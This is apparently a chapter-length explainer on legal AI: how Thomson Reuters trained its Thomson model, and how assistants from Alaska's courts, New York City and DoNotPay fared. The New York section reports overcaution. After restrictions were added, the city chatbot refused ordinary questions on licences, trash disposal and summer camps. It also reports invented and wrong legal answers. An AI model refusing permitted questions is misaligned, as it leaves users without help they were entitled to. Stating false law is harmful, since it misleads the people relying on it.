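Training clearly made the model better at legal work. But when Thomson and the model it was built from could both use Westlaw to answer a set of research questions, Thomson scored only 1.6 points higher, and its citations were slightly less reliable.

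Chen and colleagues trained the model in four stages. The hours in this table follow from the run times they published.

| Stage | What it was meant to improve | Hours on Nvidia B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | Neutrality on political topics | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | Knowledge of law, tax and news | 36,337 |
| Preference training | Quality of answers, use of search tools | 1,002 |
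| Reinforcement learning | Research, drafting and citation | 50,504 |

The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing time. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, lawyers' pay, suppliers and earlier experiments. Much of the $40 million went into research and software the company can reuse, but another publisher would also have to pay for lawyers, engineers and failed experiments, so $450,000 is a poor estimate of its total cost.

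Thomson comes in two sizes. Anyone can download the smaller one, which has 35 billion parameters. The scores below are for the larger one unless stated otherwise.

### Starting from Qwen and changing its politics

The larger Thomson started as Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, meaning others can download its parameters and train them further. It could already reason and follow instructions, so Thomson Reuters skipped the most expensive part of building a model.

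Political neutrality matters to Thomson Reuters because it owns a news agency, and Qwen scored only 51.5% on the company's neutrality test. The first stage, developed with Imperial College London, dealt with this and produced an intermediate model called Snowdon.

The researchers first looked for the pattern inside Qwen that goes with slanted answers. They gave it some prompts that tended to produce such answers and some neutral ones, recorded its internal activity just before each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, in the space of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. They then edited selected tables of parameters, W:

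W′ = W + b(vᵀW), where vᵀb = −λ

The condition on b means the new table contributes 1 − λ times as much in the direction v as the old one did. With λ at 0.8, a fifth of the pattern remains. Many choices of b meet this condition, and the researchers picked the one they expected to change the model's other predictions least.

Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Experts corrected a model's answers to follow the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles from an open project, and language models produced further corrections. For each pair, training lowers

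loss = −log σ(β[h(chosen) − h(rejected)])

Here h is the logarithm of the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability before training, averaged over the answer's tokens. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between the two answers' h values affects the loss. Before training, both values of h are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If h rises to 0.1 for the chosen answer and falls to −0.1 for the rejected one, with β at 5, the loss drops to 0.31. The loss could also drop if both answers became less likely, as long as the rejected one fell faster, so the researchers added some ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer.

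Snowdon scored 85.3% for neutrality, and the finished Thomson 97.3%.

### Selecting and rewriting the archive

DatologyAI, a data company, helped select 200 billion tokens for continued pretraining from a pool of more than 19 trillion, which combined public text with Thomson Reuters' own archive. Kardos-Nyheim reports that less than 10% of the publisher's content has gone into this stage so far, and argues that Thomson's weaker areas are those where the company hasn't yet used the relevant content. That can't be true of all of them, because the model's weakest area is coding, and Westlaw has little material on it.

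The selection worked roughly like this:

1. Programs converted the documents to one format and removed duplicates.
2. They took out text that shared a run of 13 words with any of the planned tests.
3. Filters dropped documents that were very short, repetitive or badly formatted, and favoured ones with a lot of relevant information.
4. The curators took more of the documents that resembled the tasks the model would have to do.
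5. A language model rewrote some of the documents in other formats.
6. The curators mixed in general text, including maths, code and web pages, to limit forgetting.

The final mix had three roughly equal parts: original documents, rewritten ones and general text.

One of the rewritten documents is a court opinion about Wisconsin prisoners whom the state had moved or was about to move to another prison. The original is dense and full of citations. The new version is a short lesson that gives the facts, asks whether the prisoners can challenge a transfer through habeas corpus (a petition against unlawful detention), and answers that they can't unless the transfer greatly changes their level of custody. This format is closer to how a lawyer would ask about the case, so the model may learn to apply the rule as well as continue the text of an opinion.

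But no lawyer checked each rewritten document. People evaluated the candidate models before one of the models did the rewriting, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text contains hallucinations, which they plan to reduce in the next version. About a third of the training text is machine paraphrase of other sources, and another third is general text. The remaining third is original documents, which include news reports and company filings as well as law, so lawyers' own explanations make up only part of it.

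### Averaging two models to limit forgetting

Continued pretraining damaged skills that Qwen had learned earlier, such as following instructions. The researchers tried gentler methods, including lower learning rates, shorter runs and LoRA, the method behind LicenseGPT. With these methods, the model forgot less but also learned less about law. After the later stages of training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

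A better approach was to train the model intensively and then average it with its earlier self:

W(merged) = (1 − α) · W(before) + α · W(after)

With α at 0.3, a parameter that was 0.50 before training and 0.70 after becomes 0.56 in the merged model. The best results came from long, intensive training with a fairly small α. After the same later training, these merged models scored higher on both legal and general tests than the version without continued pretraining.

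This is the most direct evidence that the selected text improves the model. However, the comparison uses standardised scores, which don't show how many percentage points the text added. It also doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of free legal text, such as court decisions, so the gain may not depend on Thomson Reuters' proprietary text.

The finished model kept most of Qwen's general abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 87.8%, compared with Qwen's 88.1%. Its clearest loss was on Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a computer's command line, where its score fell from 54.0% to 48.3%. Legal training probably didn't cause this drop, because Snowdon had already fallen to 47.7%.

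### Turning the library into questions

A model trained on a rule may still fail to apply it, so the next stage turned the publisher's content into questions for models to answer. A language model picked out passages with enough substance and wrote questions that the passages answered. Several models then answered the questions without seeing the passages. In one variant, a critic that could see the passage gave the answering model one hint at a time, such as a missing point or an error to fix. A model judge with access to the passage then picked a better and a worse answer for direct preference optimization (DPO). Lawyers had written the source passages but took no part in generating the questions and answers.

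Another method built exercises from the structure of court opinions. For example, a language model extracted the facts, issues and rules from an opinion about prosecutors who had directed a police investigation. The exercise was to find the rules that decide whether the prosecutors had immunity. The wrong answer consisted of real rules from the same opinion that concern other issues, such as when a city is liable. These exercises target a mistake the Stanford researchers often saw legal tools make, which was relying on real law that didn't apply.

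To find the best mix of training collections, the researchers then tried many mixes on the small model and refined the most promising ones on the large one. A larger share of one legal encyclopedia correlated with better factuality (r = 0.42), while a larger share of *Black's Law Dictionary* correlated with worse contract understanding (r = −0.51). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a highly reliable source can still be poor training material for a particular task.

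A second round of DPO taught the model to search before answering. In a test on news questions, Qwen answered 81.4% of initial research requests without using its search tools, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. The first round of DPO had already cut this share to 14%. The second round's training pairs matched an answer written without searching with one that began with a search.

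Other pairs taught the model to summarise sources faithfully. In one pair, both summaries describe English guidance on McKenzie friends, who help people without a lawyer in court. The rejected summary states that a court may let them speak for a litigant in "exceptional circumstances", a condition that the guidance doesn't contain.

### Rewards for citing Westlaw

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model trained on tasks that included questions written by lawyers. For the hardest research questions, partner-level lawyers spent months writing rubrics. Kardos-Nyheim says the company also wanted the model to have commercial judgement drawn from recent practice. An indemnity, for example, is often important in a commercial contract but seldom in a nondisclosure agreement, and a model that flags both as urgent wastes a lawyer's time.

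For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares them:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group with an average reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.8 gets A = 2, so training makes it more likely. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets A = −1 and becomes less likely.

Five of the rewards concern citations:

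| Reward | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Validity | The cited authority exists in the database |
| Diversity | The answer doesn't keep citing the same source |
| Alignment | The written citation and its link lead to the same document |
| Format | The citation is complete and correctly laid out |
| Factuality | The cited source supports the claim |

The diversity reward is the count of different sources divided by the sum of √n, where n is the number of times the answer cites each source. An answer that cites one case four times and another once gets 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

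The factuality reward is the average score across all claims. A claim scores 1 if its cited source supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the cited source is irrelevant, and 0 if the source contradicts it.

In the smaller model, this stage raised the share of claims fully supported by a cited source from about 47% to 65% and cut the share of uncited claims from 13% to about 1%. But the share of claims contradicted by a cited source peaked at 9% and ended almost unchanged. The scoring may be partly responsible, since it penalizes misstating a source barely more than citing an irrelevant one.

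None of the five rewards checks whether a cited case is still good law, though a separate exercise trained the model to identify paragraphs that overrule others.

### Which stage produced which gain

These are some of the scores before and after the main stages, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
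| Answering from supplied documents | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Legal research with the publisher's tools | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of all ten legal categories | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |

The whole gain on LegalBench came from realignment, before the model had trained on Westlaw. A correction for political slant seems unlikely to teach a model law, so Snowdon may just be better at giving answers in the form the test expects. The effect may also be specific to the larger model, since realignment raised the smaller model's score by only 0.6 points.

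On Harvey's benchmark, which consists of longer legal assignments, realignment lowered the model's score by 14.3 points and the later stages raised it by 29.4, so almost half of the later gain made up for the earlier loss. Chen and colleagues had checked Snowdon for damage and found its general ability within a point of Qwen's, but they tested its faster mode, without step-by-step reasoning, and focused on knowledge and comprehension. Their check could easily have missed a decline in long tasks that require tools.

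About 84% of Thomson's total net gain over Snowdon across the ten legal categories came from three of them: legal research, Harvey's assignments and answering from documents. This suggests that the later stages mainly taught the model how to carry out legal work. We can't separate the effect of continued pretraining precisely, because the researchers didn't publish these scores for the model immediately after that stage.

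Two of the later steps were measured. The first round of DPO raised scores by 5.6% on summarising, 4.7% on legal reasoning and 1.9% on LegalBench, relative to the scores before it. Since Thomson still finished just below Snowdon on LegalBench, continued pretraining or reinforcement learning probably lowered that score by about two points. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on whole research tasks raised citation support from 0.62 to 0.80 and completeness from 0.71 to 0.79.

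General factuality covers everyday facts and whether a model notices contradictions or gaps in a text. Thomson appears to have lost 2.5 points here compared with Qwen. However, Qwen scored about 71.6% in another experiment by the same researchers, and compared with that score, Thomson would have gained about two points.

That experiment also suggests that much of the training's effect was to make the model more consistent. The researchers had each model write three answers and then combine them into one. On four groups of tests, this raised Qwen's average from 65.1% to 71.2%, closing about 90% of the gap to Thomson's single-answer average of 71.9%. The method needed no new training, but made Qwen roughly four times as expensive to run. Thomson reached 73.9% when it combined answers too.

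Despite its legal training, Thomson doesn't reliably handle overruled cases. In one test, a user tells the model to draft an argument based on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. The published score combines this test with another. If that score is a simple average, Thomson responded correctly about 63% of the time, compared with about 81% for Qwen, 33% for Snowdon and 99% for Claude Opus 4.8. The later stages reversed much of the decline caused by realignment, but Thomson still did worse than the model it started from. Lawyers should still check that every case Thomson cites is good law.

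### Training or access?

Thomson Reuters' July 2026 results announcement included a test with 53 legal research questions from its own experts. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, while two leading rivals could search the open web. Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, which here means citation support, and the rivals scored 0.65 and 0.68. All three had similar scores for completeness.

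Ambrogi objected in LawNext that this mostly compares sources. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that the company had also tested other models with access to its content. That test used a simpler setup than CoCounsel's. Four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall, and Thomson scored 0.89.

The scores that Chen and colleagues later published cover more models, all with the same tools:

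| Model | Overall | Citation support | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.8% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Thomson | 88.9% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Completeness makes up about 40% of the overall score and citation support about 35%. Relevance and consistency make up the rest, and nearly every model did well on both.

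Ambrogi was right. Qwen had better citation support with Westlaw than Thomson did, even without any of Thomson Reuters' training, and far better than the rivals using the web. The advantage the company advertised in July therefore came mostly from the Westlaw library.

Training seems to make research more complete. Thomson's lead over Qwen is small, and the test had only 53 questions, but the same pattern appears in two other fields. Completeness rose from 0.63 to 0.75 on tax questions and from 0.61 to 0.69 on journalism questions, while citation support fell by 0.03 and 0.01, respectively. More complete answers make more claims, which may be why a slightly smaller share had support.

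The smaller model improved on its base model in both measures. Its citation support in legal research rose from 0.84 to 0.87, and its completeness from 0.71 to 0.81. It apparently received the citation rewards during whole research tasks, whereas the larger model received them only while practising the final report. Training the larger model the same way might improve its citations too.

These results strengthen the case for connecting a strong general-purpose model to Westlaw. The publisher has other reasons to own a model, though. Running Thomson costs it less than using the most expensive rivals would, and it depends less on those rivals' prices and plans.

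### What the lawyers preferred

The company also asked 35 attorney-editors to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. The editors wrote 3,035 tasks, about two thirds of them legal. Thomson had its legal and news tools, and the other models had web search.

| Opponent, legal tasks | Thomson preferred | No preference | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 9% | 28% |
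| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 16% | 30% |

The lawyers liked Thomson's answers for being more complete and useful, rather than more often correct. Thomson led its opponents by 5 to 10 points in completeness and 6 to 9 in usefulness, while its ratings for legal soundness ranged from 1.2 points lower than theirs to 2.4 points higher.

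Attorney-editors write Thomson Reuters' legal content, so they may favour answers in their own style. If the answers contained links to Westlaw, those could also have revealed which answers came from Thomson.

In a follow-up test on legal tasks, the lawyers preferred the full system to Thomson with only news search by 57% to 24%, which suggests that Westlaw access matters a great deal. But the full system beat Thomson with no tools and without its detailed instructions by only 41% to 40%. Perhaps irrelevant news stories made the news-search answers worse. It's also possible that answers written without tools often read just as well, and that the lawyers didn't check every citation. In that case, a preference test wouldn't measure the main benefit of a legal library.

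### The outside evidence so far

The July announcement also compared Thomson with rivals on standard tests. LawNext reports that Thomson used extra computing time on some of them, while GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. Hron said the extra time raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789. It seems to have mattered more on PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult legal questions. Thomson led that test in July with 35.2%, against 33.3% for GPT-5.5, but Chen and colleagues later reported that Thomson scored 31.6% for a single answer.

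Vals AI independently tested the larger Thomson on Legal Research Bench, where it had no access to Westlaw. With partial credit, it scored 73.4%, or 78.6% when it combined several answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% in the paper by Drozdov and colleagues, though possibly on a different selection of the questions. Thomson looks considerably weaker without its publisher's library. The technical report omits the stricter all-pass score, which Vals AI treats as the main result.

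No one seems to have published an independent test of the smaller model yet. It would be a good one to test because its base model, Qwen3.6-35B, is also free to download, so researchers could give both models the same legal questions and free sources. In the company's own tests, training raised the smaller model's legal average from 72.7% to 75.2%.

### Who may train on Westlaw?

Thomson Reuters can train on Westlaw because it owns the editorial content. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that sold a competing AI legal search tool, asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from another company, LegalEase. LegalEase's lawyers had written the legal questions and answers in them with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law in decisions. Ross trained its tool on the memos, and Thomson Reuters sued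 in 2020.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He reasoned that choosing and wording a point of law takes enough creativity for copyright, even though nobody owns the decision itself. He also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, mainly because Ross had used the material to build a competing product. That could harm both Westlaw and a potential market for AI training data.

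Bibas noted in his ruling that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross's tool found existing passages from court decisions and did not write answers, so a company that trained a language model on headnotes could argue that its use is different. It would still face the objection that it was competing with Westlaw.

Ross appealed before any trial. In June 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed to consider whether the headnotes are original enough for copyright and whether the copying was fair use. It heard argument in December 2025.

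Under Bibas's reasoning, anyone may train on court decisions but needs a licence to copy headnotes for a competing research tool. The other large legal publishers could still train on their own commentary, while a start-up would have to pay for such material or hire lawyers to write it. Thomson Reuters' own position isn't entirely simple either, because Chen and colleagues report that they had permission to use all the data they added, but they had no control over what Alibaba used to train Qwen.

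## Assistants for people without a lawyer: Alaska, New York City and DoNotPay

Alaska's courts, New York City and a company called DoNotPay have all offered assistants to people without a lawyer, with very different amounts of checking. A lawyer who doubts one of Thomson's answers can read the cited case, but these users usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A woman whose mother has just died, for example, might ask whether she needs a court case to inherit the house and act on the answer the same day.

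### Legal information and legal advice

Legal information explains in general terms what the rules are, how a procedure works and what each form is for. Legal advice applies the law to one person's situation and recommends what to do. For example, "You can object to a will if someone forced your mother to sign it" is information, while "You should object, and you will probably win" is advice.

American states generally reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers, though they define the term differently. Courts also have to stay neutral. If a brother and sister are fighting over a will, both may ask the court's clerks for help, and a clerk who told the sister how to win would be taking sides in a case the court has to decide.

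Legal information is hard to separate from legal advice in a real conversation. Alaska's team tested its assistant with questions such as "Which creditors do I pay first?" Alaska's probate code sets an order of payment, so stating that order is information. But suppose the user adds that the estate owes a funeral bill, a hospital bill and a credit card debt, and has enough money for two of them. Ranking those three debts for her is close to advice, but it is also the answer she needs, because someone who manages an estate and pays the wrong creditor can become personally liable.

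An assistant that must give legal information rather than advice can repeat the general rule or decline to answer. This restriction also favours a narrow subject, since a small court team can check everything its assistant might need for one kind of case, but not for every legal problem a person could have. The Alaska Court System's FAQ, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, describes both limits. AVA cannot tell users what to do in their case, predict what will happen or review a form they have filled in. It also doesn't answer questions about other kinds of cases or other states' laws.

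These limits lower the risk of harmful answers, but they also remove much of what people want from a lawyer. A refusal can also do harm if the user then misses a deadline or goes to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

### How Alaska built AVA

AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. In NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the court system's administrative director, Stacey Marz, says she wanted a low-cost version of the state's family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports American courts, provided an initial grant. The legal AI company LawDroid, run by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the chatbot.

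AVA's content came from the court's own self-help pages. According to Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a February 2025 webinar, the developers extracted common questions from official material and turned them into question-and-answer pairs. The team added each reference and response only after legal vetting. AVA's material is therefore more like Fraunhofer's expert-written privacy answers than a library of statutes.

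Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, lists the people involved: the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys. The attorneys were needed to review content, run tests and give feedback. Runyon adds that a first project of this kind often takes about 30% of each team member's time. For five or six people, that is about 1.5 to 1.8 full-time jobs.

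AVA retrieves the court's material to answer questions and links to the pages it relies on. The team also instructed the model not to use anything else, but a model can still draw on what it learned in training. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although the state has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the NCSC, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

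Alaskan court staff can easily spot an invented law school. In testing, AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles, which is a less obvious error. Runyon also mentions inconsistent responses. As with the lawyers' tools, vetting the source pages couldn't prevent either problem.

Early versions of the assistant offered condolences. User testing showed that testers were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed the condolences.

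### From 91 test questions to 16

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members asked AVA each question, recorded the response and evaluated its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot to bring its answers closer to the approved content.

The questions in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) are realistic and often specific to Alaska. They include whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit, who inherits shares in an Alaska Native corporation, and how to stop relatives stealing from a house in a distant village. Other prompts, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," test whether AVA recognises its limits.

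Running and marking all 91 questions took too long, so the team settled on 16. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that these included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and basic ones that people are likely to ask often. That is a sensible way to choose them, but the Court Leader list of 16 contains no requests for representation and no questions about domestic violence or crime. It therefore tests the quality of AVA's probate answers but hardly tests whether AVA declines requests it shouldn't handle.

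Sixteen questions are also too few to show that an assistant is reliable. If AVA got 5% of answers wrong, and each error were independent, it would still answer all 16 correctly about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). With 91 questions, the chance of a perfect score would be below 1%. The team had used these questions to improve AVA, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of how well it would answer new ones.

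The court doesn't seem to have published an accuracy rate for AVA. Marz wanted it to be "100% accurate", which is the right goal when a wrong answer can damage an estate, but a test this small couldn't confirm that it was.

Britain's government has tested a public assistant on a much larger scale. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. Alaska is unlikely to collect that many probate questions, but it could add real ones to its test as people ask them. The court keeps transcripts, and according to its FAQ, outside organisations may audit the answers and publish a report.

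### A year late, and cheap to run

AVA was supposed to take three months, but it had taken well over a year and three months by the time the court released it in January 2026. Souza attributes the delay to the care needed to get the answers right.

Martin told NBC News that running 20 questions through the model cost about 11 cents under one technical setup, so 10,000 questions would cost about $55. Nearly all the cost is staff time, which continues after launch because OpenAI and other developers regularly replace the models that such chatbots run on. Martin expects to check AVA regularly and to update its instructions or switch models when necessary. Each switch requires new tests, since a new model may handle the same pages differently.

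The pages also need upkeep. Beagle+, a similar chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, uses a program to check its source pages for changes every night. Cyberjustice contrasts this with AVA's fixed, manually vetted collection. If Alaska changed the rules on small estates, someone would have to revise the court's web page and any question-and-answer pair made from it. Nightly updates avoid that second step, but they also bring in any new mistake on a page at the next update. Legal experts had reviewed more than 5,300 of Beagle+'s conversations by February 2025, which is probably a better safeguard than either method of updating.

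Even with that much review, published accuracy figures for Beagle+ differ. Cyberjustice puts the improvement from a newer model at 70% to 90%, while Runyon, writing the same month, gives 99% for legal conversations. Neither explains what counted as accurate.

The court's website still offered AVA in May 2026, and nobody seems to have reported its withdrawal or published an audit since. Marz no longer thinks a chatbot can do what the helpline's staff do, because some answers are inaccurate or incomplete, but she hopes better models will change this.

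AVA's instructions are to read the linked pages and check every answer. A user can see whether an answer matches its linked page, but she may not notice that a different page covers her situation. If she has to read everything anyway, AVA is mostly a good search tool, which may still be a real help to someone who doesn't know the word "probate".

Courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota are trying a more controlled approach with the Litigant Portal, which they are building with the nonprofit Free Law Project (Frank, 2026, *A Summer of Site Visits*). Users can click through a fixed series of steps or ask an AI assistant that uses the same court-provided content. Court experts test the steps against real scenarios and revise them on the spot. A lawyer can check every branch of the fixed steps, but not every answer a chatbot might give. However, the fixed steps only work for situations the court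 has anticipated.

### New York's chatbot and the law on tips

New York City's chatbot covered a much wider subject. The city launched it for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the city's promise of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

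The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it with basic questions in early 2024.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | New York law bars employers from keeping any part of a worker's tips |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | A 2020 city law requires shops to accept it, with some exceptions |
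| Do landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | The city has banned discrimination based on lawful source of income since 2008, with some exceptions |

A restaurant owner who followed the answer on tips would owe workers money. These questions all have settled answers that don't depend on the details of a particular business. Answering them means giving legal information rather than advice, so the chatbot didn't go wrong by straying into advice.

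### Why official pages weren't enough

The city doesn't seem to have published which passages the model received, so the causes are partly guesswork. Two of the wrong answers would be right in much of the United States, because no federal law requires shops to take cash and many states let landlords turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A model that found no relevant city page and fell back on its training could easily produce both answers. Quartz pointed out that the city's website stated the rule on rental assistance, but the 2,000 pages were about running a business and may not have included it.

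Taking workers' tips is unlawful throughout the country, so that answer needs another explanation. The model may have misread a genuine page about the rule that sometimes lets employers count tips towards the minimum wage, and taken it as permission to keep the money. Lawyers' research tools have misread genuine court decisions in a similar way.

An official web page is also a weaker vetted source than it sounds. The people who wrote it checked it for readers of the city's website, not for a program that might combine it with other pages to answer any question a landlord asks. Alaska's team tested the answers as well as the pages. An employment lawyer asking New York's chatbot 50 obvious questions would probably have found the error about tips in an afternoon.

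### The city's response

Several days after the errors became public, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot online. Julia Stoyanovich, a researcher at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, promised that the city would fix the problems.

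The city improved some answers, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The disclaimer may help the city in a dispute, but it doesn't help the restaurant owner, because the answer about tips was wrong whether it is called information or advice.

The restrictions also made the chatbot refuse questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it refused questions on topics including business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was limited to New York City government. It refused a question about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors asked again. It couldn't help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a full reply when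 the word order was slightly different. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

The auditors point out that these failures matter most for people who speak English as a second language. The failures also show that testers need to repeat questions and rephrase them the way users would, rather than asking each one once in tidy English.

Meanwhile, New York City had made its chatbot's task harder by adding content from 311, the city's general information service, in March 2025. The chatbot then covered far more than business rules. Alaska, by contrast, responded to errors by expecting less of its chatbot.

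### What does 95% accuracy mean?

City officials told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors objected that officials had divided by the number of prompts recorded rather than the number of questions asked. Using all the questions, the auditors put accuracy at 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025.

Even that may be generous, because it relies on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate, and the auditors doubted the reports behind it. The August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some in their own tests.

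User feedback doesn't reliably show how often the answers were wrong. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 users rated a response. Fifty of those ratings were negative, or 71% by the auditors' calculation. City officials preferred to divide by all responses, which gives about 2%, but people who left no rating weren't necessarily satisfied. The 71% is a poor measure of the error rate too, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating. A landlord who wanted to hear that vouchers were optional might also have rated a wrong answer positively.

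To find the actual rate, someone who knows the law would have to mark a random sample of real conversations. The auditors recommended structured testing designed to provoke mistakes. Officials rejected the recommendation, saying they already did such testing, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors couldn't tell from the summary how often the city tested or whether it had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

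Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, put the chatbot on a list of possible budget savings in January 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test was over.

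### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a service for contesting parking tickets. It later sold subscriptions to a much wider range of legal help and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It marketed itself as a replacement for lawyers, while AVA, according to its FAQ, does not give legal advice.

In early 2023 DoNotPay's founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have its software coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, which would be legal advice under almost any definition. He dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

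The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused DoNotPay in a September 2024 complaint of deceiving customers, not of practising law without a licence. DoNotPay had promised that people could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate basis for claiming that its service performed like a human lawyer.

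In its complaint, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not trained its technology on a comprehensive and current collection of federal and state laws, regulations and court decisions, or on applying them to facts. It also alleged that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal features, and that the company had not hired lawyers to do so.

The complaint also covers a tool for small businesses. DoNotPay claimed the tool could check a company's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged that the tool did not work as advertised.

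DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying these allegations, so no judge heard the evidence, and the case doesn't establish how often the service gave bad advice. Its letters about parking tickets may have been good. The FTC's point was that the company couldn't know whether its product matched a lawyer's work if it had never asked a lawyer to check.

Under the final order, which the FTC announced in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The company must not claim that its service performs like a lawyer or another professional unless it has enough reliable evidence. It must also keep records and report to the FTC on its compliance.

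A good test of such a claim would give customers' problems to both the service and lawyers, then have other lawyers mark the results without knowing who wrote them. Vals AI compared research tools with lawyers in much this way, but its questions came from law firms and were already clear. DoNotPay's customers have to describe their own disputes and may leave out the fact that decides the case, so the test should also measure whether the service prompts them for it.

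The order doesn't require DoNotPay to run such a test, train on better legal sources or hire a lawyer to review its documents. The company can keep selling the documents if it stops claiming, without evidence, that they are as good as a lawyer's.
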